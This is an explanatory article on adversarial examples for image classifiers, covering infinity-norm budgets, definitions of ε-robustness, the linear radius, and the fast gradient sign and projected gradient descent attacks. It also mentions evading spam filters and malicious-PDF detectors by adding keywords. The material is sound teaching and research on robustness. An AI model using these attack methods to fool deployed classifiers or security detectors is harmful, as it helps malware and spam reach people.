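# Adversarial examples under an infinity-norm budget: what ε-robustness means and where it fails

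## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, a researcher takes a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly and changes its pixels by amounts that most people would not notice. The classifier then puts the altered photograph in a different class, often with high confidence. Since 2013 such images have become a standard test of image classifiers. The tester sets a limit, written ε (epsilon), on how much each pixel value may change, and asks whether any change within that limit alters the classifier's answer. If none does, the classifier is ε-robust at that image.

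### Images, classifiers and gradients

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has one number for its brightness in a greyscale image, and three in a colour image, for red, green and blue. Ordinary image files store each of these pixel values in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255, so that every value lies between 0 and 1 and one step of the original scale is 1/255, or about 0.004. The values, listed in a fixed order, form a vector x. We can treat x as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and measure the difference between two images as the distance between their points.

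A classifier is a function that takes such a vector and returns a score for each possible class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Neural networks normally rescale their scores to be positive and add up to 1, and papers report the top score as the network's "confidence". Answers with a confidence of 99% are not guaranteed to be right 99% of the time.

The loss is a number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a score of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the network's internal constants, called weights, in many small steps to reduce the average loss over a large set of labelled images. The training algorithm finds the direction of each step by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which lists how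 fast the loss would rise as each weight increased.

An attacker can use the same machinery with the roles exchanged. The weights now stay fixed, and the attacker computes the gradient with respect to the pixel values. Suppose that a four-pixel image has the gradient (2, −1, 0.5, 0). Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 then raises the loss by about 0.02, darkening the second by 0.01 raises it by about 0.01, and a small change to the fourth has next to no effect. For a small change δ to the whole image these effects add up:

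J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

Here J is the loss, θ the weights, y the correct label and ∇ₓJ the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker wants to increase the loss, and the gradient shows which way to change each pixel to do that. The same method can steer an image towards a chosen class. OpenAI's blog post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the example of an airplane photograph. The attacker finds the direction that increases the probability of "cat" and changes the image slightly in that direction.

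Research on adversarial examples often uses three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a vector of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a vector of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains photographs of varying dimensions, and its usual version has 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds. Researchers generally crop each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it, which gives a vector of 150,528 numbers.

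### Four ways to measure a change

Whether a change counts as small depends on how we measure it. If an attacker turns a four-pixel image with values (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90) into (0.20, 0.53, 0.66, 0.90), the change is (0, +0.03, −0.04, 0).

The infinity norm of this change is the largest absolute value among its entries, 0.04. It is also called the max norm and written L∞ or ℓ∞. The Euclidean norm, or L2, is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 0.07. The L0 measure, which is not strictly a norm, is the number of values that changed, 2.

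Two other changes to the same image show how far the measures can disagree.

| Change to the four pixel values | Infinity norm | Euclidean norm | L1 norm | L0 measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, +0.03, −0.04, 0) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 2 |
| (+0.04, −0.04, +0.04, −0.04) | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 4 |
| (0, 0, 0, −0.40) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |

The first two changes are equally large in the infinity norm, although one of them alters every pixel. The last change is the smallest in L0 because it alters only one pixel, which it darkens drastically. An attacker limited in the infinity norm can therefore alter the whole image, as long as no single value changes much, while an attacker limited in L0 can change a few pixels by any amount.

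The gap between the infinity norm and the Euclidean and L1 norms can widen as the number of pixels grows. If every one of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet image changes by 8/255, a commonly used limit, the infinity norm of the change is 8/255, or about 0.03. The Euclidean norm is about 12, and the L1 norm is about 4,700, the same total change as switching 4,700 values from 0 to 1.

### From spam filters to the panda

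Spammers were altering their messages to get past filters well before anyone altered photographs to fool classifiers. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces adversarial examples for simple spam filters to two papers from 2004. It credits two groups with independently finding an effective general method in 2013, using the gradient to guide the search for adversarial examples.

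One group came from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) illustrated their method with a linear classifier that told MNIST 3s from 7s by a weighted sum of the pixels. They started from a correctly classified 3 and followed the gradient in steps that each changed the total grey level by 10 on the 0–255 scale, up to a limit of 5,000. This limit on the L1 norm averages a little over six grey levels per pixel. The classifier soon labelled the image a 7, though the image only weakly resembled one. When the researchers added a term that favoured images similar to real 7s, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits. Limiting the size of the change therefore did not by itself determine what the altered image showed.

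Their main experiment concerned malicious PDF files. The detectors used counts of keywords in a file's internal structure, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector. Biggio and colleagues wanted a distance measure to reflect the attacker's effort, and here the L1 norm of the change was the number of keywords added. For photographs, distance came to represent how different two pictures look.

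The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), was studying deep neural networks and did not particularly have an attacker in mind. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* starts from the expectation that a network that recognises objects well should not react to a tiny change in a picture, because such a change cannot alter what the picture is of. To test this, they took an image x and a wrong label l and looked for the change r with the smallest Euclidean norm such that the classifier assigns x + r to l and every value of x + r stays between 0 and 1. This optimisation problem is hard to solve exactly, so they found approximate solutions by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the label l.

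"Intriguing properties of neural networks" introduced the term "adversarial examples" and reported finding them for every image tried, on every network studied. One of these networks was AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier. The paper shows several photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, each beside a near-identical copy that it labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 such examples was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two steps of an 8-bit image.

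A comparison on MNIST shows that the direction of a change mattered much more than its size, so the networks were not simply fragile to any disturbance. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as strong, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

The image that made the subject famous appeared a year later in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The paper replaced the slow search with the fast gradient sign method, which uses a single gradient computation and moves every pixel value by the same amount ε. The method was applied to a photograph of a panda and GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. GoogLeNet classified the original photograph as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It classified the pattern of changes on its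 own, which looks like coloured static, as "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, and the sum of the two as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

Goodfellow and colleagues give the panda's ε as 0.007 on GoogLeNet's own input scale, where it corresponds to one 8-bit step. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same number would be nearly two steps. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a note for general readers, Goodfellow adds that the change applied to the network's 32-bit input and was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture. Anyone who saved the "gibbon" as an 8-bit file would therefore get the panda back. The finding about GoogLeNet still stands, but the panda is a poor model of an attack by someone who can only upload a file. The limits now in common use are larger, and a change of eight steps survives in an 8-bit file.

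### The broad and the narrow definition

The term has two meanings in the literature. In the broad one, which OpenAI uses, an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) also adopt this meaning in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, because they think the important thing about such an input is that an adversary supplied it. An advertisement that a spammer creates from scratch as a picture to get past an email filter therefore counts as an adversarial example, even though there is no original from which to measure a change.

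Most research on image classifiers defines an adversarial example more narrowly, as a correctly classified image plus a change whose norm is at most ε. Gilmer and colleagues found this definition in well over fifty papers. They doubt that real attackers keep to its limits, but they also explain why it became common, which has to do with labels.

Showing that a classifier has made a mistake requires knowing the right answer, and for an arbitrary new image, a person has to supply it. An attack program may try thousands of candidate images for each photograph in a test set, too many to label by hand. Under the narrow definition, each candidate is close to an image that already has a label and inherits that label, so a computer can score the whole test. Gilmer and colleagues call this "label propagation" and note that it covers only a small fraction of all possible images; automatic evaluation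 is difficult for the rest. By their account, Goodfellow and colleagues meant the narrow version as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems.

The same shortcut makes it possible to generate training data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples, and described the procedure as replacing a human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points. The shortcut also gave the field a common measure of success. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recall in *Position* that success was easy to define for images, since an attack only had to make a small change, under some given measure, that caused the classifier to get the image wrong. They say that the community adopted the norm as a proxy for visual similarity because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack. They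 also call this toy problem "largely unsolved".

All of this depends on the copied label being correct, and Goodfellow and colleagues gave two reasons to think it would be. The first is that an 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to a change in which every entry is smaller than that. This argument supports the infinity norm in particular, because that norm limits each value separately, as the file format does. But in their MNIST experiments they set ε to 0.25, about 64 times as much, where the argument no longer applies. For those experiments they gave the second reason: MNIST images are essentially binary, ink or no ink, and people read the altered digits without difficulty. That is an observation about human readers and one set of images, so researchers would have to check it again for every other dataset and every other ε.

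## What does it mean for a classifier to be ε-robust around an input?

The definition of ε-robustness leaves the true label out altogether. It compares the classifier's answer on one image with its answers on the images nearby. Write f(x) for the class that a classifier f assigns to an image x. In essentially the form that Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, gave, f is ε-robust at x if

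f(x′) = f(x) for every valid image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

An image is valid if all its pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The ε-ball around x is the set of valid images within ε of x.

ε-robustness is hard to establish mainly because the classifier must give the same answer on every image in the ball. Failing to find an exception, even after many attempts, doesn't prove that none exists. A classifier that gives a different answer on just one image in the ball is not ε-robust there, though it would almost certainly pass a test with random noise.

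The validity condition matters mainly for very dark and very bright pixels. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) enforces it by clipping each value after every step of the attack. With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, a value of 100 can move to between 92 and 108, but a value of 250 can move only to between 242 and 255.

A classifier that is robust around an image x at some ε is also robust there at every smaller ε, so one number, the robustness radius, can describe its robustness at x. The radius is the distance from x to the nearest image that the classifier labels differently. Bastani and colleagues compute two statistics from the radii across a test set: the share of images whose radius is at most ε, and the average radius among those images. Two classifiers may both fail on 40% of images at ε = 8/255, but one may typically fail after a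 change of one brightness level and the other only after a change of seven.

### Robustness and the right label

A classifier can be ε-robust at an input it labels incorrectly. For example, it meets the definition if it gives the label "dog" to a photograph of a cat and to every other image in the ball. Robust accuracy is stricter, because it is the share of test images for which the classifier gives the correct label throughout the ball. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right, and is ε-robust at 60 of those 90 and at 7 of the 10 it gets wrong. It is then ε-robust at 67 images, but its robust accuracy is 60%. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the ball includes the original image.

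The usual formula is for the opposite quantity, robust error. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define it as an average over worst cases:

robust error = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + δ) ≠ y} ]

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the classifier gets the changed image wrong and 0 if it gets it right, so the maximum is 1 if any allowed change δ causes an error. E is the average over images x and their labels y, in practice over a test set, and robust accuracy is 1 minus the result. Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker can pick a different δ for each image. The test would be easier to pass if the maximum were outside the average, which would force the attacker to use one δ for all images, or if a second average replaced the maximum, which would measure resistance to random noise.

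Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the same formula with the loss in place of the 0-or-1 error. Training can reduce the resulting quantity step by step, and adversarial training is an attempt to minimise it.

The y in the formula is the label of the original image, which the changed image inherits. Tramèr and colleagues make this explicit with a labelling oracle, a function that returns the true label of any image, or a "garbage" label if the image shows nothing recognisable. In practice the oracle is a group of people. Robust accuracy measures agreement with the oracle throughout the ball only if the oracle gives every image in the ball the same label.

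Papers differ on what counts as a successful attack, often without saying so. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions into three. Under "prediction change", the answer on x′ must differ from the answer on x. Under "corrupted instance", it must differ from the true label of x. Under "error region", it must differ from the true label of x′ itself. For a photograph of a cat, the definitions give these verdicts:

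| Classifier's answer, x → x′ | True label, x → x′ | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat → dog | cat → cat | success | success | success |
| dog → dog | cat → cat | no | success | success |
| cat → dog | cat → dog | success | success | no |
| cat → cat | cat → dog | no | no | success |

All three definitions agree if the classifier is right on x and the true label stays the same throughout the ball. ε-robustness uses the prediction-change definition, and robust accuracy uses the corrupted-instance definition. When the true label changes within the ball, both measures can penalise a classifier for correctly changing its prediction, as in the third row. Diochnos and colleagues note that a classifier that is right about every possible image can still score badly on both. Neither measure counts the error in the fourth row, where x′ is what Tramèr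 and colleagues call an invariance adversarial example.

The definitions can produce very different numbers. Diochnos and colleagues analysed a simple problem in which the inputs are strings of random bits and the attacker flips as few bits as possible. Suppose the true rule is "yes if these 5 bits are all 1", but a learning program has settled on a rule that requires those 5 bits and 95 others. Changing the learned rule's answer takes about 50 flips on average, because about half of its 100 bits start at 0. Reaching a string that it gets wrong takes only two or three flips, because the attacker only needs to set the 5 relevant bits to 1. The correct answer is then "yes", while the learned rule still returns "no". Measured by prediction change, the learned rule looks very robust because it doesn't respond to a change that matters.

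Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for this reason. It is hard to apply because researchers usually have no labels for the changed images (*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, 2019). Standard tests use the corrupted-instance definition and assume that the true label stays the same.

### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

A classifier that labels every image "frog" is ε-robust at every image for every ε. On CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the test images are frogs, its clean accuracy and robust accuracy are both 10%. Training can produce such classifiers. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks assigned the same class to every image, although ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers.

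Any classifier that uses at least two labels fails to be ε-robust somewhere. Suppose a classifier labels one image "cat" and another "dog". No pixel value differs between them by more than 255 levels, so the first image can be turned into the second in 32 steps that each change every value by at most 8 levels. Each image along the way lies in the 8/255-ball around the one before it. If the classifier were 8/255-robust at all of them, the label could not change at any step, and the last image would also be labeled "cat". The argument works for both 8-bit files and continuous pixel values. More generally, it applies to any set of inputs in which any two members can be connected by steps no longer than ε.

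For this reason, researchers claim robustness only around chosen inputs, usually the images of a test set. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that if a classifier is ε-robust at two images and gives them different labels, the images must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise some image would lie in both balls and would have to be given both labels. At 8/255, the two images must therefore differ by more than 16 levels in at least one pixel value, as two unrelated photographs nearly always do. No two valid images are more than 1 apart, so at ε = 0.5 or above no classifier can be robust at two images that it labels differently. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this limit by noting that an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey.

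Some definitions of robustness cover all inputs at once. Leino and colleagues let the classifier abstain, and require only that no two images within ε of each other receive different labels, where abstaining doesn't count as a label. The classifier then abstains in the strips between classes. A classifier that always abstains would also meet this requirement, so the share of correct answers must be reported too. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) instead requires robustness only where the top score exceeds the runner-up by some margin, and looks for the smallest margin at which this requirement holds.

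### The exact radius of a linear classifier

The robustness radius is very hard to compute for most neural networks, but for a linear classifier it can be calculated in one line. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and picks one of two classes by the sign of the score w·x + b.

Suppose that the score is positive and the attacker wants to lower it. Changing the value xᵢ by δᵢ changes the score by wᵢδᵢ. With |δᵢ| ≤ ε, the best the attacker can do at that pixel is to move the value by the full ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|. The pixels do not interfere with one another, so the attacker does this at all of them and lowers the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁. The answer survives as long as this is less than the score. The radius is therefore

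|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁

A linear classifier with weights w = (1, −1, 1, −1) and b = 0 gives the four-pixel image x = (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) a score of 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.1. Since ‖w‖₁ = 4, the radius is 0.1/4 = 0.025. An attacker with a slightly larger budget, ε = 0.03, can darken the first and third pixels and brighten the other two to get x′ = (0.57, 0.53, 0.47, 0.53). The score falls to −0.02, and the classifier switches class. An attacker who could change only the first pixel would have to darken it by more than 0.1, four times the radius.

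The formula ignores the limits at 0 and 1, which make no difference here because all four values are near the middle of the range. But a white pixel cannot get brighter, so the true radius can be larger for images with pure black or white areas.

The L1 norm appears in the formula because the budget limits the infinity norm. If the budget limited the Euclidean norm, we would divide by the Euclidean norm of w instead. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives both versions and extends them to several classes. For each other class, it divides the gap between that class's score and the top score by the corresponding norm of the difference between the two weight vectors. The smallest result is the radius.

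They also use the formula to attack neural networks. Their program treats the network as linear near the current image, takes the step that would just reach the boundary between classes, and repeats until the answer changes. The method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change that alters the answer, so the size of the change it finds is only an upper bound on the radius.

### The shape and size of the ball

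*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) describes the linear radius as half the side of the smallest cube around x that touches the boundary between the classes. The ε-ball is a box because each pixel can take any value from ε below to ε above its original value, regardless of what the other pixels do. With two pixels the ball is a square, and with three it is a cube. The attack on the four-pixel image used the full budget at every pixel, so the perturbed image is at a corner of the box.

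In high dimensions, the corners of a box are much farther from its centre than the middles of its faces. Changing one pixel value by ε reaches the middle of a face, at Euclidean distance ε from the centre, while changing all n values by ε reaches a corner, at distance ε√n. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, these distances are about 0.03 and 1.74. For ImageNet at ε = 4/255, the corners are about 6.1 from the centre.

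A Euclidean limit therefore allows different attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses a Euclidean budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 alongside the infinity-norm budget of 8/255. The corners of the infinity-norm box are more than three times as far from the input as the Euclidean budget allows. But the Euclidean budget lets an attacker change one pixel value by 0.5, about sixteen times what the box allows. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so robustness under one budget does not imply robustness under the other.

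The number of images in the ball is also hard to picture. At 8/255, each 8-bit pixel value can stay the same or change by up to 8 levels in either direction, which gives 17 possibilities. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If none of them is within 8 levels of 0 or 255, the ball contains 17³⁰⁷² different 8-bit images, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰. The ball around an entirely black image is smaller because its values can only go up, but it still contains about 10²⁹³¹ images. Even at 1/255, the ball around an image with no values at 0 or 255 contains about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images.

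Nobody can test every input within ε of the original. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known algorithm stays fast on all cases as the networks grow. Researchers can instead run attacks, which overstate robust accuracy whenever they miss an adversarial example, or use proof methods, which may fail to confirm robustness that exists.

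### How the budgets outgrew the reason for them

The precision argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which applies to problems with well-separated classes, justifies only budgets below 1/255. But a ball that small around an 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image, so every classifier of 8-bit files is automatically ε-robust around that image. The requirement constrains a classifier only when attackers can feed unrounded numbers directly into the network, as in the panda example. Any budget that lets an attacker alter a file needs another justification.

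The budgets in common use are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, or about 76, 8 and 4 brightness levels. Goodfellow and colleagues, who made the precision argument, had themselves gone beyond 1/255 on MNIST and on a rescaled version of CIFAR-10, where they used 0.1. Later papers justified their budgets by human perception instead. In 2016 Bastani and colleagues used 20 levels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and said they wanted changes too small to affect how people classify an image. Kurakin and colleagues tried budgets from 2 to 128 levels on ImageNet and then kept to at most 16, because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) even cites Goodfellow and colleagues for the idea that the infinity norm matches human perception better than the Euclidean norm does.

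Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 for MNIST and 8 levels for CIFAR-10. They say that the allowed changes should capture perceptual similarity, but they don't argue for either number. The 2ε condition helps explain why a budget as large as 0.3 is feasible on MNIST. Images with different labels have to differ by more than 0.6 in at least one pixel, and images of two different digits usually do, since one has ink where the other is blank. That makes robustness possible at 0.3, but it doesn't show that every image in the ball still depicts the same digit.

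Researchers took a while to settle on values of ε. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) uses 0.3 for MNIST, 4/255 for CIFAR-10, and 0.005, little more than one pixel level, for a reduced version of ImageNet. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), Qin, Martens and colleagues tested both 16/255 and 4/255 on ImageNet. At 16/255, none of the three training methods they compared kept accuracy under attack above 8%, while at 4/255 their own method reached 47%. They suspected that 16/255 was too large. In the attacked images, they saw what appeared to be parts of objects from other classes laid over the original.

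This is hard to reconcile with the slight noise that Kurakin and colleagues described at the same budget. The difference may be partly because Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ordinary network, while Qin and colleagues tested networks trained to resist attack. If so, whether people notice a change of a given size depends partly on the network under attack, and no single ε can guarantee that a change stays invisible.

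RobustBench fixed the budgets at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took these values from earlier papers and justified them on the grounds that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball. This is a weaker requirement than invisibility, since people may well notice a change to a picture of a cat and still see a cat. Croce and colleagues also call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient.

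*VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, and 8/255 is now largely a convention. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses 8/255 for most datasets, a choice it describes as "similar to all previous works", but lowers the budget to 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a greyscale dataset, partly to avoid changing the true labels. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 for medical images and repeats the comparison at 8/255. The larger budget slightly lowered the robust models' accuracy on unaltered images but didn't change the overall pattern of results.

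## How can changes of a few brightness levels flip a prediction?

A classifier's prediction depends on thousands of pixel values, and an attacker can change nearly all of them at once, each in the direction that favors a wrong prediction. Each change has a tiny effect, but the effects add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* makes this argument first for a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and then extends it to neural networks.

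### Small changes that add up

As in the calculation of the linear radius, the attacker lowers the score most by moving every value by the full ε against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εmn for a classifier with n inputs and weights of average absolute size m. The infinity norm of the perturbation is ε for any number of inputs, but the change in the score grows with n.

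A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values. Suppose m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing one value by ε moves the score by about 0.0003, but changing all 3,072 can move it by 0.96. If the classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of the score, this is enough to lower an image's score from 0.5 to −0.46 and switch its class.

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 8 levels. The infinity norm is the same, but about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. After n tosses, one kind typically outnumbers the other by about √n, which here is 55. The score therefore moves by about 55 × 0.0003, or 0.017. The aligned change is √n times as effective as the random one. For the random change to have the same typical effect, each value would have to change by more than 400 levels, but the scale has only 256.

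The factor is exactly √n only if all the weights have the same magnitude. In general, the aligned change moves the score by ε times the L1 norm of the weights, and the random change typically moves it by ε times their Euclidean norm. For weights drawn from a normal distribution, the factor is about 0.8√n, or 44 in this example.

Something similar holds for many neural networks. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that random noise must be about √n times as large as an adversarial change in the Euclidean norm to flip a prediction, provided that the boundaries between classes are flat enough near the image. If an attacker can combine only k randomly chosen directions, the change must be about √(n/k) times as large as with all of them. With 1% of the directions, that is only about ten times as large, and the attack is still much stronger than random noise. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*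 (2020) reports that the boundary looks far away in most random cross-sections through an image. That fits the MNIST result of Szegedy and colleagues, whose networks still classified half the digits correctly under noise far stronger than the adversarial changes.

### The fast gradient sign method

In a neural network, the gradient of the loss takes over the role of the weights. For a small change δ, the loss rises by about δ · ∇ₓJ, which is the sum of δᵢgᵢ over all pixel values, where gᵢ is the gradient's entry for value i. Each term can be maximised separately. With |δᵢ| ≤ ε, the largest possible value is ε|gᵢ|, and the attacker reaches it by moving the value by the full ε in the direction of the sign of gᵢ. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

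x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The attacker then clips any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.

For the four-pixel gradient (2, −1, 0.5, 0) and ε = 0.01, the change is (+0.01, −0.01, +0.01, 0), which raises the loss by about 0.035. A change proportional to the gradient, with the same infinity norm, would be (+0.01, −0.005, +0.0025, 0) and would raise the loss by about 0.026, because it changes the second and third pixels by less than ε. The *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), a guide to a software library of attacks, omits the sign function from its formula. Without it, ε no longer limits the change to each pixel.

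For a linear classifier, the method finds the exact worst-case change within the box. In the 2014 experiments, at ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a linear logistic regression model on MNIST 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. At the same ε, a maxout network, which is a neural network built from linear pieces, misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Both models were undefended, and the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

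*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* treats the success of such a crude attack as evidence that neural networks behave almost linearly. Designers build them from nearly linear parts because that makes them easier to train. The paper also plots a maxout network's scores for the ten digits against ε along the attack direction. The scores form long straight segments, and the wrong answers persist over a wide range of ε. This persistence doesn't fit the suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets scattered through the space of images, like the rational numbers among the reals.

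If random noise has little effect on the score, training on it should give a network little protection against an attack. The researchers trained maxout networks on digits with random changes of up to ε per pixel, and the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial digits, about as many as without the noise.

The linear account can also explain why an adversarial example made for one classifier often fools another. If two classifiers learn similar weights from the same data, the same change will mislead both. The researchers gave digits altered to fool the maxout network to a shallow linear classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The rate was 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which is much less linear and responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern.

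### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once, at the original image, and assumes that it holds throughout the ball. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack, computes it again after every small step:

1. Choose a random starting image in the ε-ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
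3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip every value so that it is within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Suppose a pixel's original value is 100 and the budget is 8 levels, so it must stay between 92 and 108. The random start puts it at 103. With steps of 2 levels and a positive gradient, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the attacker clips to 108. If changes elsewhere in the image then make the gradient negative, the value goes back to 106. Clipping each value separately gives the nearest image in the ball because the ball is a box. This clipping is the "projection" in projected gradient descent. The "descent" is on the negative of the loss, since the attacker is increasing the loss.

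When the loss is curved, several small steps can raise it even where one large step would lower it. Suppose changing one value by d levels changes the loss by 6d − d². The slope at d = 0 is positive, so the fast gradient sign method uses its whole budget of 8 levels and lands at d = 8, where the loss is 16 lower than at the start. The best change is d = 3, which raises the loss by 9. With steps of 2, the iterative attack moves to d = 2, then to 4, then back to 2, and both values raise the loss by 8. In a real network, the best direction for one pixel also depends on the changes to the others.

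On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks classified 56.1% of images correctly under the single-step attack, but only 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% under twenty. Networks trained only against the single-step attack had no robustness to the iterative one at large budgets, though at smaller budgets the loss was often close enough to linear for the two attacks to find similar images. The linear account is therefore a good approximation near the original image and gets worse as ε grows. Some adversarial changes pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a purely linear account would have predicted a lower loss.

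An iterative attack could still get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even if another image in the ball has a much higher loss. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended at very different images, but with similar losses. The researchers conjecture that no gradient-based attack will do much better, though they do not rule out isolated images with a much higher loss.

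### Are many pixels enough?

Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that having many inputs does not by itself make a linear classifier easy to fool. Adding pixels increases the attack's effect on the score, εmn, but it can increase the score itself just as much.

In one test, enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, about fifty times as many, did not make a linear classifier easier to fool. Its error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of the digits took a change with a Euclidean norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

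They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier has weights near 0 on the left half and near 1 on the right. With an average weight m of about 0.5 and n = 10,000 pixels, an attack at ε = 8/255 moves the score by εmn, or about 157, but a typical image's score is about 2,500 from the boundary. To reach the boundary, the attacker must turn the right half mid-grey, and people would also see that image as halfway between the classes.

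The linear argument gives the effect of an attack on the score, but whether the prediction changes also depends on how large the score was. The exact radius of a linear classifier is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, so it accounts for both. This does not explain why trained classifiers have scores so small compared with their weights.

Tanay and Griffin suggest an answer that they call boundary tilting. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can put large weights on the directions with little variation, and ordinary test images will barely reveal it. For example, suppose each input has two values. The first is 0.2 in one class and 0.8 in the other, and the second always lies between 0.499 and 0.501. These two classifiers give every such input the same label:

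| Score | Radius at (0.8, 0.5) |
|---|---|
| (x₁ − 0.5) | 0.3 |
| (x₁ − 0.5) + 100(x₂ − 0.5) | 0.003 |

The second score gives a heavy weight to a value that hardly varies in the data. An attacker can reach the boundary by changing that value by less than one brightness level. The boundary has tilted until it passes very close to the data. Tanay and Griffin calculate that if the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of points.

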